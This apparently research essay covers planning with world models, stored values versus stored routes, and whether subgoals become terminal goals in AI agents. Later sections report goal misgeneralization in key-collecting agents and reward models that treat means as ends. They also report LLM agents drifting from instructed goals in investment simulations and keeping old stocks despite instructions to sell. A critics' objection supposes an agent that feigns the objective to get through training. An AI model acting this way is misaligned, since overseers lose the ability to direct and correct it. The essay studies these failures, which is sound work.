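When an agent plans far ahead, a better world model keeps prediction errors from building up from step to step, but the agent still has just as many sequences of actions to choose from.

In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) separated the two difficulties using simulated tasks in which an agent sees only images. Their planner draws 300 candidate action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, draws 300 more around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The researchers then replaced the learned model with the simulator, so every prediction was exact.

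Success rose only from 66% to 77% on a cube task and fell slightly, from 88% to 86%, on a two-room task. In 127 of the 139 failures on the cube task and 86 of the 87 on the two-room task, none of the candidates at either recorded planning step would have reached the goal. When there was a good candidate, the planner almost always ranked such a candidate first. The result covers only two tasks and one search budget, and a larger budget might have helped.

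For the delivery robot, 1 sequence in 16,384 works, so 300 randomly chosen candidates have about a 1.8% chance of including it, however accurate the model is.

Gao and colleagues improved the search by adding a second network that learned from demonstrations which actions suit a given start and goal. The planner began its search from the most similar demonstration. Success rose to 95% with the cube and 99% in the rooms. The planner now had stored knowledge of promising actions, like that in AlphaGo's policy network, but not of the value of states.

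### The value inside MuZero's model

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, plans with a learned world model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports superhuman play in the board games and record results on Atari games. MuZero turns an observation, such as a Go board or a screen, into a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. For any action, it predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. It also predicts a policy and a value for each hidden state, and its tree search uses all of these predictions.

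MuZero is trained to match its predicted reward to the real one, its policy to the move probabilities from the search, and its value to the rewards that followed. Its hidden state does not have to describe the board or the screen, so it can drop any detail that doesn't affect these predictions. This resembles state abstraction by value and is circular in the same way, because the model learns from the values which differences matter. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes such a model as useful insofar as it preserves reward, value, reachability and the causes that matter for action.

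MuZero is therefore poor evidence that a world model can replace stored value. A delivery robot trained this way would learn to ignore the office lights, and if its job changed to saving electricity, neither its values nor its model would be much use. However, MuZero, like AlphaZero, estimates the value of whole states rather than storing a fixed value for each subgoal.

### Planning towards a picture of the goal

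Some recent robots plan in a learned model without a value function. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a large model on video and then trained a predictor on about 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. Given a picture of the goal, the robot samples possible actions, predicts the result of each one in the model's internal representation, and chooses the action whose result is closest to the picture. The distance to the picture serves as a cost-to-go, and the robot can calculate it for any goal.

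The robot in *V-JEPA 2* looked one action ahead and took 16 seconds to choose each action. It reached a target position in every trial, and it picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere in 80% of trials. For the cup task, people gave it two extra pictures, one of the cup in its grip and one of the cup near its destination. Without them, the arm would have had to move away from the position in the final picture to fetch the cup, and a planner that always reduces the distance to that picture will not do that. *V-JEPA 2* reports that looking further ahead is difficult because prediction errors grow and the number of possible action sequences increases exponentially.

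*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a second model that predicts over much longer stretches. A planner uses it to find a rough route to the goal, and the first predicted state on that route becomes the subgoal for the short-range planner. Given only a picture of the goal, a robot picked up a cup and placed it in 70% of trials with two models and in none with one.

The longer steps help with both difficulties of planning. To predict two seconds ahead, the short-range model needs up to 16 consecutive predictions, while the long-range model needs only one. The long-range model was less accurate up to about one second ahead and more accurate beyond a second and a half. Using longer steps also leaves the planner fewer choices to search.

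Success falls as the horizon grows in two simulated tasks, one where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position and one where it crosses mazes it has not seen before. The table compares planning with one model, planning with two, and HIQL, which learns a value function and uses it to choose subgoals.

| Task | One model | Two models | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% | 55% |
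| Block, goal 50 steps away | 55% | 78% | 30% |
| Block, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% | 20% |
| Maze, 5–8 squares | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Maze, 9–12 squares | 84% | 95% | 73% |
| Maze, 13–16 squares | 44% | 83% | 48% |

In these tests, planning with computed subgoals worked better than learned values at every distance, although every method got worse as the distance grew. Testing on new mazes put learned values at a disadvantage, and even the longest tasks were short.

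*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver et al., 2026) gave each level its own representation, so the higher levels could leave out details. In a maze where the agent controls a four-legged robot, the higher levels kept the robot's position and lost the pose of its legs. Success rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three, and the planner used less computation. A planner with the same levels but a single shared representation had little more than half the three-level success rate, so the abstraction accounted for much of the gain. A fourth level lowered success to 63%.

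The system dropped details it could not predict far ahead, without being told which to ignore and without using values to find out. This avoids the circularity of value-based grouping, but it has limits. The abstraction appeared only where some features changed much faster than others, and there was little of it in the tasks with blocks and cubes. Details that are hard to predict can also matter. If a caretaker leaves the depot door open at random, a robot that ignores whether the door is open would fetch a key even when it does not need one.

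### Language models with a symbolic planner

Language models can supply the input for an older kind of planner. *Think Small, Plan Smart* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model reads a task in ordinary words and lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. A planner then searches many small sets of actions in parallel, using A* with FF's estimate. On four groups of tasks, including stacking blocks and fetching objects with a mobile robot, the system raised the success rate by about 21% on average compared with earlier systems that combined a language model with a planner.

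The planner stores no values, and a separate program checks every plan. But people have to describe the actions in advance, so the system has an exact model of a very small world. Tang and colleagues point out that the search space still grows exponentially even though each estimate is quick to compute, so they divide the space up.

### Minecraft and the longest horizon

The longest of these tasks is collecting a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to do this in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. The agent learned a world model from 2,541 hours of recorded play, then practised inside that model without interacting with the real game.

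Dreamer 4 does not plan when it plays. It uses its world model to train a policy, with the help of a value function that estimates the reward beyond the end of each imagined stretch of play. So the agent with the longest horizon used its world model to learn stored value instead of doing without it. In 1,000 one-hour games, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%.

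The stored value also reaches only a short way ahead. Its discount factor of 0.997 gives a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) = 333 steps, or about 17 seconds at 20 steps a second. To cover the rest of the 20 minutes, the researchers prompted the agent with a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks leading to the diamond. The policy and value function both take the current task as an input, so the value of gathering wood, for example, applies only while that is the task.

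## Storing routes and distances instead of worth

Dreamer 4 had to learn what each situation was worth for every task on a fixed list. An agent can also store knowledge that doesn't depend on the task, such as how to get from one situation to another and how long that takes. When it receives a goal, it can use this knowledge to calculate what each subgoal is worth, then discard the results afterward.

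### Move sequences for the Rubik's Cube

Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, stored routes as fixed sequences of moves, called *macros*. His simplest example is the 8-puzzle, the 3 × 3 version of the 15-puzzle. The program moves the empty square to the centre, then brings the tiles to their goal squares one at a time in a fixed order. For each tile, it stores one macro for every square where the tile might be, and it looks up and plays the one that matches. Each macro brings its tile to the goal square and leaves the earlier tiles in place, although it may move them along the way. Thirty-five macros are enough to solve all 181,440 arrangements.

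A program can solve any of the 4.3 × 10^19 positions of the 3 × 3 × 3 Rubik's Cube without search, using 238 stored sequences of up to 14 moves. If it places the edge pieces first, the first piece can be in any of 12 places, either way round, which makes 24 cases. The next piece has 22 cases, and the one after that has 20. The program needs only about one sequence for each case, so the number of sequences is roughly the sum of the case counts for all the pieces, while the number of positions is their product.

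The program learned this table in under 15 minutes, with one search outwards from the solved cube. According to Korf, learning it takes about as much work as solving a single position by searching from subgoal to subgoal. However, the solutions average 86 moves, about five times as many as necessary. His later program found the shortest solutions, but it stored 173 million distances and searched hundreds of billions of nodes per cube.

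Storing how much each subgoal is worth would not have helped. Korf calculated the true distance to the goal for all 3.7 million positions of the 2 × 2 × 2 cube and compared it with four obvious measures of progress, such as the number of pieces in place. None was a useful guide. For almost every score, the average distance was within 10% of the average for all positions, 8.76 moves. Positions whose scores were closest to the solved cube's were farther from the goal than average. Having a piece in place is useful only to a program that has a method for placing the rest without losing it.

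A macro table is built for one goal, but the program can use it to reach any other position. It finds one solution from the starting position to the table's goal and another from the target to that goal, then plays the first solution forwards and the second backwards. This roughly doubles the number of moves and works only if every move can be undone.

The method also requires the pieces to have an order in which how a move affects each piece depends only on that piece and the ones before it. The 8-puzzle has such an order if the empty square comes first, because how a move affects a tile depends on where the empty square is. Many everyday tasks may not have such an order.

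### Hub junctions in road networks

Route planners have to handle any start and destination. Without stored routes, the standard method is Dijkstra's algorithm, which visits junctions in order of distance from the start until it reaches the destination. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) surveys faster methods that prepare the road network in advance.

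*Contraction hierarchies* rank the junctions by importance and remove them one by one, starting with the least important. If the shortest route between two neighbours of a removed junction ran through it, the program adds a direct shortcut between them. To find a route, the planner searches from both ends at once, moving only to more important junctions. Both searches reach the most important junction on the shortest route. Each shortcut records the junction it skips, so the planner can turn the result back into a list of roads.

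*Hub labels* avoid even this short search. Each junction stores a label listing its distances to a small set of hubs, chosen so that any two junctions share a hub on a shortest route between them. Suppose a depot's label lists a roundabout 3 minutes away and a motorway junction 10 minutes away, and an airport's label lists the same two hubs at 35 and 25 minutes. The fastest trip from the depot to the airport takes the smaller of 3 + 35 and 10 + 25, which is 35 minutes.

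The table gives results from Bast et al. for the road network of Western Europe, which has 18 million junctions. The times are for finding the length of the shortest route between two random junctions.

| Method | Memory (GiB) | Preparation | Average time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 0.4 | None | 2.2 seconds |
| Contraction hierarchies | 0.4 | 5 minutes | 110 microseconds |
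| Hub labels | 18.8 | 37 minutes | 0.56 microseconds |
| Table of all distances | 1.2 million | 145 hours | 0.06 microseconds (estimate) |

Hub labels give exact answers about four million times as fast as Dijkstra's algorithm. Their speed also depends less on the length of the trip than the speed of search methods does. Unlike the pattern databases for the Rubik's Cube, they do more than shorten the search by a fixed number of steps.

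These methods work because road networks have a hierarchy, in which most long routes pass through a few important junctions. On some other kinds of network, the same methods are hardly faster than Dijkstra's algorithm.

### Expected visits

Hub labels answer one kind of question, which is how to reach a single place at the lowest cost. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced a more general store called the *successor representation*. It is a table *M* with a row and a column for every state. The entry *M*(*s*, *s′*) is the number of future visits to *s′* that the agent can expect if it starts in *s* and follows its usual policy. A visit *k* steps away counts as γ^*k*, where γ is the discount factor. If *r* lists the reward for being in each state, then

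*V* = *M* · *r*,

which means that the value of a state is the sum of its expected visits, each multiplied by the reward there. To see why, let *T* be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step under the policy. As *Reward Bases* sets out, the value is *r* + γ*Tr* + γ²*T*²*r* + …, and taking *r* out of the sum leaves *M* = *I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + …, where *I* counts the visit to the starting state.

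In a three-state version of the delivery, the robot drives from the yard to the office and on to the depot, where the trip ends. With γ = 0.9, *M* is:

| Starting from | Visits to the yard | Visits to the office | Visits to the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Office | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Depot | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a delivery to the depot earns 10 points and nothing else earns any, the yard is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, the office 9 and the depot 10. If the customer redirects the parcel to the office and that delivery earns 5 points, the robot can use the same *M* to calculate that the yard is now worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, the office 5 and the depot 0, without driving or searching. If the customer cancels and there is no other job, every reward is zero, so every value is too. A robot that had stored only the values would still have 8.1 for the yard.

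### Stores for large problems

*M* has an entry for every pair of states, so large problems need a more compact version. *Successor features* count a few quantities that matter for rewards instead of visits to every state. For example, a robot that fetches the key and delivers the parcel can expect one delivery and seven minutes of work. At 10 points per delivery and −1 per minute, this plan is worth 3 points. If a delivery earns 20 points, the plan is worth 13. If the customer cancels, it is worth −7, and staying in the yard is better.

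*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes how an agent can improve on its stored policies in the same way. The agent uses the new weights to calculate the value of each action under every policy, then takes the action with the highest value. Successor features are useful only for rewards that the chosen quantities can express. For example, a robot that counts only deliveries and minutes can't calculate its reward for driving quietly.

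A *goal-conditioned value* is a value function that takes the goal as a second input. If reaching the goal earns 1 point and nothing else does, the value is γ^*n* when the goal is *n* steps away, so the network in effect stores distances. From the yard without the key, an open depot door is five actions away, so the value is 0.9^5 = 0.59. Lo and colleagues point out that the local models in Goal-Space Planning, which the agent uses to calculate what its subgoals are worth, are goal-conditioned values.

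*Forward-backward representations*, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, compress expected visits without a hand-picked list of features. One network outputs a list of numbers *F* that summarizes where an action leads, and another outputs a list *B* of the same length for each state the agent might reach. Together they approximate the expected visits:

*M*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) ≈ (*F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *B*(*s′*)) ρ(*s′*).

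Here ρ(*s′*) is how common the state *s′* is in the training data, and *z* is a list of numbers that represents the task. When the agent receives a new reward function, it takes two steps:

1. Take a sample of states from the training data, multiply each state's *B* by its reward, and average the results. This gives *z*.
2. In each state, choose the action with the highest *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*.

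The number in step 2 is the action's value, because multiplying the approximation of *M* by the rewards and summing over all states gives *F* · *z*. If the task is to reach one particular state, *z* is that state's *B*. Training covers many values of *z*, so the agent has a different policy for each task.

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) used this method to train Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body. In theory, the method finds the best policy for any reward if the lists are long enough and the data cover every situation, but a model with short lists and patchy data tends to collapse to a few policies that perform badly. The researchers therefore steered training towards recorded human movements. Without further training or planning, Meta Motivo could imitate a movement, reach a pose or maximize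 a new reward, and it was competitive with methods trained for each task.

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) transferred the approach to a real humanoid robot with 29 joints, which could also be prompted with rewards, poses or movements. In simulation, an idealized version with complete information scored 299 on reward tasks. The version that could run on the robot scored 222 with randomly varied physics and 207 in a different simulator. When its first attempt at a task was not good enough, a short search for a better *z* improved it without retraining the networks. *P-BFM* (2026) extends the method to uneven ground by learning the intended movement separately from the adjustments that the terrain requires.

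Researchers call these systems *behavioural foundation models*. *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025) notes that the name also covers goal-conditioned policies trained by other methods, so not every such model stores expected visits. The reward tests of Li and colleagues are good evidence that one store can serve many tasks. However, the tests lasted 500 steps, or about ten seconds of movement, so they are not good evidence that it can handle long tasks.

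### How many tasks make routes worthwhile

Storing routes is better when there are many tasks, because the same store serves all of them, whereas a store of values grows with each new task. For the road network, a table of the distances from every junction to one destination has 18 million entries and takes 72 megabytes at four bytes per entry. Hub labels for the whole network take as much memory as about 280 such tables. A courier with forty depots would therefore do better to store forty tables, but a service that accepts any address needs the labels. Contraction hierarchies are slower per query but take no more memory than about six tables.

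An uncompressed successor representation uses storage much less efficiently. The delivery robot's 32 states need 32 values for each task, while *M* has 1,024 entries, so *M* takes less space only if the robot has more than 32 tasks. With a million states, *M* has 10^12 entries and takes four terabytes, while the values for one task take four megabytes. Stored routes therefore suit broad sets of tasks only if the world has enough structure to compress them, such as hubs, a few relevant features or pieces that can be placed in order.

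Sharing also shortens the time before stored knowledge saves more computation than it took to learn. If a robot visits a warehouse twice a year, a stored value for the warehouse key may take decades to save that much. Knowledge of the roads around the warehouse gets there sooner because it is useful on other trips too. Routes can also help with a task nobody foresaw, as long as it takes place in a part of the world the agent knows, whereas a table of values for that task can't be made until the task exists.

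### Where stored routes go wrong

*M* depends on the policy the agent followed when it learned *M*. Suppose a road leads from the yard past a gatehouse to a workshop, and the robot always turns back at the gatehouse. *M* then contains no visits to the workshop from the yard or the gatehouse, so a new reward of 100 points at the workshop does not change the value of either place.

*M* also goes wrong when the world changes. If someone blocks the road between the office and the depot, the robot finds out at the office and corrects the office's row of *M*. The yard's row still contains 0.81 visits to the depot, so the robot sets off from the yard on a delivery it cannot complete.

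Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated both problems in small mazes. They compared several agents. Each agent learned about a change only where it happened and then had to choose a route from the start.

| What the agent relies on | Reward in a new place | Usual path blocked | Larger reward off the usual route |
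|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values, with one step of look-ahead | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| *M*, learned from its own journeys | Adapts | Fails | Fails |
| *M*, recalculated from single steps before each choice | Adapts | Adapts | Fails |
| *M*, updated by replaying stored experience | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts |

Each remedy takes extra computation. Recalculating *M* before every choice requires working through the whole table of single steps, which is practical only in a small world. The replaying agent could do its updates while idle, but in the last test it replayed 10,000 remembered steps. With too little replay, it could adapt only to a reward in a new place.

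People show a similar pattern. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, people learned sequences of images that led to rewards. They adapted better when the rewards changed than when the links between the images changed. Neither stored values alone nor full planning alone would have produced this difference. People did adapt partly to the changed links, so they probably combine stored predictions with some planning.

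Travel times change much more often than the layout of the roads, so some route planners keep their ranking of junctions and recalculate only the lengths of the shortcuts. Bast and colleagues report methods that take account of current traffic in under a second. Other planners store distances to a few landmarks and use them as a heuristic for A*. If travel times only increase, the old distances still never overestimate the cost-to-go, so A* still finds the shortest route, though the search may take longer.

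Behavioural foundation models have the same weakness as *M*. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* defines them for a fixed environment, so they are tested on new rewards but not on a new floor surface. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) tries to relax this requirement by adding a network that encodes how the current environment behaves. Long-range stores are also prone to the errors that build up in learned values, because *F* and *B* are trained on their own later estimates.

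### Consequences for premise 5

Premise 5 conflates the need to store something with the need to store what subgoals are worth. The road planners are strong evidence for the need to store something, since a few minutes of preparation replace seconds of search on every trip. But they store how places connect, and recalculate how useful each hub is for each new destination. Storing the worth of subgoals is still better for an agent with a few stable tasks, like the courier with forty depots, or for one whose world has too little structure to compress.

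Stored routes also weaken the case for storing the worth of general-purpose resources such as money. An agent with a forward-backward model of its world could sample a thousand likely future tasks, turn each one into a *z*, and average the value of having the money across them. That takes a thousand short calculations and no search, and the result changes when the likely tasks change. This is only a possibility so far, because existing models control bodies for a few seconds at a time and don't deal with money.

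An agent that stores routes can also learn values that serve purposes other than its current task. Li and colleagues trained their robot's policy with two more value functions, one that penalizes unsafe movements, such as pushing a joint to its limit, and one that rewards movements that look human. Both take *z* as an input, so their estimates depend on the task, but their purposes are the same for every task. The designers added them for safety and style, not so that the robot could avoid searching.

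## When a stored value becomes a goal in its own right

Suppose the depot removes its lock for good, and the delivery robot still drives to the office for the key every day. The detour alone doesn't show that the key has become a terminal goal, because the robot could be acting on any of three things:

- A *corrected estimate* changes as soon as the robot learns that the final goal or the situation has changed. A robot with a corrected estimate keeps fetching the key only if it hasn't found out about the lock or has another use for the key.
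- A *lagging estimate* is a stored number that used to be right. It still depends on the final goal, but only through experience, so it changes late.
- A *detached worth* no longer depends on the final goal, and further experience doesn't bring it down. Only this is terminalization.

An experimenter can test whether an agent values a subgoal for its own sake by making the subgoal useless or changing the final goal, then seeing whether the agent stops pursuing the subgoal. Someone who eats spinach only for their health will stop when they learn that it isn't healthy, but someone who has come to like it will keep eating it.

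The experimenter has to run the test long enough to distinguish a stored value that is slow to update from one that no longer depends on what the key earns. Suppose the key's stored value is 3 points and moves a tenth of the way towards the robot's latest experience on every trip. Once the key earns nothing, a value that is still updating falls to about 1.4 after seven trips and 0.3 after 22, so five trips would be too few to tell the two apart.

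Money is harder to test than a key because it helps with almost any final goal. An agent that keeps saving after its task changes may expect to need the money for the next one. The experimenter needs to use a task with a known end, after which money buys nothing, and check whether the agent still saves in the last round.

### Whether larger plans need new goals

Some alignment researchers think the distinction between means and ends is misleading. On their view, a mind starts with a few early goals, finds strategies for reaching them, and builds further strategies on those. The older strategies become hard to change because so much depends on them. Plants have similarly kept the genes for chlorophyll because later genes evolved to work with them. These researchers conclude that a mind can't create a goal without making it terminal to some degree, just as a company can't hire people without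 giving them some influence over how it works.

Critics have questioned this last premise. In a small problem, an agent can work out its actions directly from its goal, and they ask why a larger plan should need new goals. A planner that keeps each subgoal together with its reason, as STRIPS does, can add many subgoals without adding any ends. In people, long use as a means doesn't always produce an end, since plenty of them work at a job for years without growing to love it. People also sometimes love an activity for its own sake the first time they try it, so an end doesn't need to start as a means.

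Yudkowsky argues that the effort of planning gives an agent almost no reason to turn its means into ends. In his paperclip example, most of the thinking goes into making the steps fit together, so an agent that hoards resources for their own sake would be hardly better at getting them than one that wants paperclips. He also points to chess, where the best programs are not made up of separate goals, such as protecting the queen or controlling the centre, that compete for the next move.

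He concedes that a planner can miss subtle conflicts with its final goal because it lacks computing power. But he doesn't consider the difference between useful and useless resources subtle, and he expects a superintelligence to notice at least what a person would. However, training may not produce an agent that checks for such conflicts.

Another argument is that pursuing something as a means gives an agent reason to protect whatever else the end requires. A robot that fetches a key in order to deliver a parcel has a reason not to drain its battery or block the depot door on the way, because it will need both. If the key were its terminal goal, it would have no such reason. An experiment could offer the robot a quick route to the key that ruins the delivery, but the result would not distinguish a lagging estimate of the key's value from a value that has become detached from the delivery.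 A single stored number leaves out these conditions in both cases, so it can do damage even before the key becomes a terminal goal.

### Whether broad training removes stored worth

If an agent has to handle many kinds of situation, a fixed value for each subgoal will be wrong in some of them, and training can correct it there. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* builds on this point in its argument about "wrapper-minds", agents whose abilities all serve one fixed goal. It argues that in a sufficiently varied training environment, no set of heuristics that fits in the agent's memory can cover everything, and whatever the heuristics jointly aim at will differ from the training objective somewhere. Training then has to build something that generates new heuristics on the spot, and it will tend to aim this generator at the objective. Scarce resources add to the pressure, because an agent that uses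 any of them on other goals will fail. The essay claims that the agent's goal will get closer to the objective as training gets broader, but not that the two will match perfectly.

If this is right, breadth works against premise 6, because the variety that makes planning expensive also exposes stored worths that don't fit. Critics of the essay raised three objections:

- Training selects for behaviour. An agent that wants something else, and pursues the objective only to get through training, scores just as well as one that wants the objective itself.
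- The agent's own choices determine what training can correct. Suppose developers try to retrain a chess program with a reward for sending its king out unprotected. The program has learned to guard its king, so it never makes the move, never earns the reward and never changes.
- The argument is in danger of being circular if "sufficiently varied" just means varied enough to produce an agent with the right goal.

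Those defending the essay replied that training would at least not improve a habit that doesn't serve the objective, unless the agent understood its training well enough to manipulate it.

The second objection applies even to very simple agents. Suppose the delivery robot learns only from its own trips and always takes the action with the highest stored value. In the yard, it has stored a value of 3 points for driving to the office and 1 point for driving straight to the door, because it used to find the door locked and have to go back. The depot then removes the lock, so the direct route is now worth 7 points and the route through the office 4. A single trial of the direct route would correct its stored value, but the robot never tries it, so the value stays at 1 and the robot fetches the key every day.

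This robot fails the first half of the test indefinitely, but the second half shows that it still has only one terminal goal. If deliveries stop earning points, every trip through the office loses points, and the robot's stored values fall until it stays in the yard.

### Agents that collected keys

A well-known experiment on means and ends in trained agents also uses keys. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents moved through mazes and earned a reward for each chest they opened. Opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had more chests than keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use.

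Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt this environment with 3 keys and 10 chests in the ordinary mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the mazes that reveal the difference. They also proved when such a mistake can remain after training. Suppose total reward runs from 0 to 1, a share α of the training mazes are revealing, and training stops when average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still meet that standard. With one revealing maze in a thousand, such a policy loses at most 0.001 on average. If 90% of the mazes are revealing after training and the mistake lowers reward by at least 0.5 in each, the average loss is at least 0.45.

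Their remedy is to train on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable result. An agent that ignores chests then trains on more mazes where ignoring them is a mistake. If training gets within ε of the best result by this measure, the agent falls at most ε short of the best achievable result in any mixture of mazes. In experiments, existing methods of this type produced more robust agents than training on randomly chosen mazes, though they sometimes failed too. The guarantee also requires designers who can create the situations that expose the agent's mistakes and score them correctly.

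A little variety in training can be enough to keep an agent from learning the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to the end, and they usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level collected coins wherever they were.

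The keys are better evidence for terminalization than the end of the level, because reaching the end is not a means to getting the coin. But even the keys don't show that a stored value became detached from the reason for it. The key-collecting networks rarely or never met a maze in which that reason mattered, so they may never have learned it. The networks also did not continue learning in the new mazes, so the experiment can't distinguish a detached value from an outdated estimate that further training would correct.

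### When the reward itself counts means as ends

Designers can also build the mistake into the reward. Marklund and colleagues model the mistaken reward as a mixture of the true reward, with weight 1 − β, and the value function, with weight β, so β measures the size of the mistake. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, an agent in their three-state environment gets the worst possible average reward once the terminal reward *M* is large enough and the chance ε of leaving the common state is small enough.

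With *M* = 20 and ε = 1/100, the agent stays in the instrumental state forever if β is more than about 6%. With *M* = 200 and ε = 1/1,000, the threshold drops to about 0.6%, because the value of the instrumental state grows with *M* while the true average reward from completing the circuit stays near 0.2 per step.

The theorem covers only this one environment, but Marklund and colleagues name two features that should make other environments sensitive. The first is that states with high reward are hard to revisit. The second is that the agent can stay in, or keep returning to, a state that has high value but a below-average reward. The video game Montezuma's Revenge has both features. The player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, and reaching the key completes the level and ends the game. In a 2018 experiment, agents learned their reward from human judgments. The learned reward was high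 at the top of the ladder because the ladder led to the key, and the agents climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

The usual way of learning rewards makes this mistake likely. People watch pairs of short clips and choose the better one, and the method assumes that they consider only the reward within each clip. If they also consider where a clip is leading, the learned reward includes some of the value of what comes later. Marklund and colleagues prove that when each clip shows a single step, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so it doesn't distinguish means from ends.

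In this case, the agent tracks value correctly. It pursues the reward it was given, and the designers included the means in that reward. Planning cost matters only indirectly, because designers often reward intermediate steps to make learning faster.

### A language model and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the first half of the test on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model saw a map of a small grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The researchers made the key useless, either by removing the locked door or by putting the key on one of two equally short paths. For comparison, they also ran the two-path grid without a key.

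| Grid | Runs in which the model picked up the key | Runs in which it reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a locked door | 100% | 100% |
| Key present, no door | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short paths, key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| The same two paths, no key | – | 75.5% |

With the door gone, 97.2% of the model's moves were still the best available. Of the rest, 75% went towards the key, but part of that is chance, because about half of random moves on an open grid bring an agent closer to any given square. The difference in success between the last two rows is small enough that it could also be due to chance. So the model has only a weak tendency to move towards the key.

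Planning cost can't explain the attraction to keys, since removing the door makes the problem easier. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because keys usually matter in the games it read about in training. If so, the association is stored knowledge that the task in the prompt doesn't fully override. Nobody has checked whether the attraction would fade if the model kept learning in grids without doors.

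### Preferences for means in larger models

A different method compares a model's preferences for means with its preferences for ends. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and calculated a utility for each outcome from the answers. They also wrote 20 short processes, each with two starting states and two final states. Suppose one starting state leads to the good final state 70% of the time and the other does so 20% of the time, and the good final state is worth 10 and the bad one 0. A model that values the starting states only as means should give them utilities of 7 and 2.

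The utilities of larger models fitted this pattern much better than those of smaller models. When the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, the fit was poor at every size, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of the fitting. Larger models' preferences therefore seem to reflect what the starting states usually lead to.

But a value that was accurate when the model learned it and was never revised would fit the results equally well, because the test never made a starting state useless or changed which ending was good. A more informative version would tell the model that the two starting states now lead to the same ending, then repeat the questions. The test also measures a model's answers to questions, which may differ from what it does in a long task.

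### Drift in long tasks

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied agents that have to drop an intermediate goal once it has served its purpose. A language model manages a simulated investment fund, and its final goal is to reduce the emissions of the companies it invests in. It is instructed to maximize profit first, until the fund reaches a certain size, and then to sell the polluting stocks and return to the final goal. The researchers made the profit phase up to 64 steps long, then watched the next ten steps.

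All four models drifted more after longer first phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, it tended only slightly to keep its old stocks. The models generally drifted more by failing to sell their old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones, even though their instructions explicitly told them to sell.

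To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. The agents mostly drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions explains little. When the agents' own replies were replaced with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. Such copying doesn't require a stored value for profit, and it resembles a habit more than a change of goals.

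Later models did better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave several 2025 models and the older GPT-4o mini a profit goal, followed by 30 steps of messages that pushed against it. Only GPT-4o mini drifted from the goal. But the newer models often drifted too when they took over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. GPT-5.1 was the only model that recovered consistently in every such test in the investment simulation. In one of these tests, most of the other models recognized the right goal and invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

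Another experiment changed the final goal itself. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers edited its original instructions to tell it to minimize emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched. The models that kept going may have failed to notice the edit. Profit was also their original final goal rather than a means to another, so this is evidence of inertia, not terminalization. The extra computation did help Claude here, and an agent that works out its goal afresh has less reason to repeat what it did before. Reasoning helped less in the other experiments, where Claude often identified the right goal but still failed to carry it out.

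Values from training also affect the direction of drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to act against those values. Violations tended to increase as a task went on. The agents drifted toward values they already had, and the study does not involve subgoals that became valuable during the task.

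### Whether planning cost is enough

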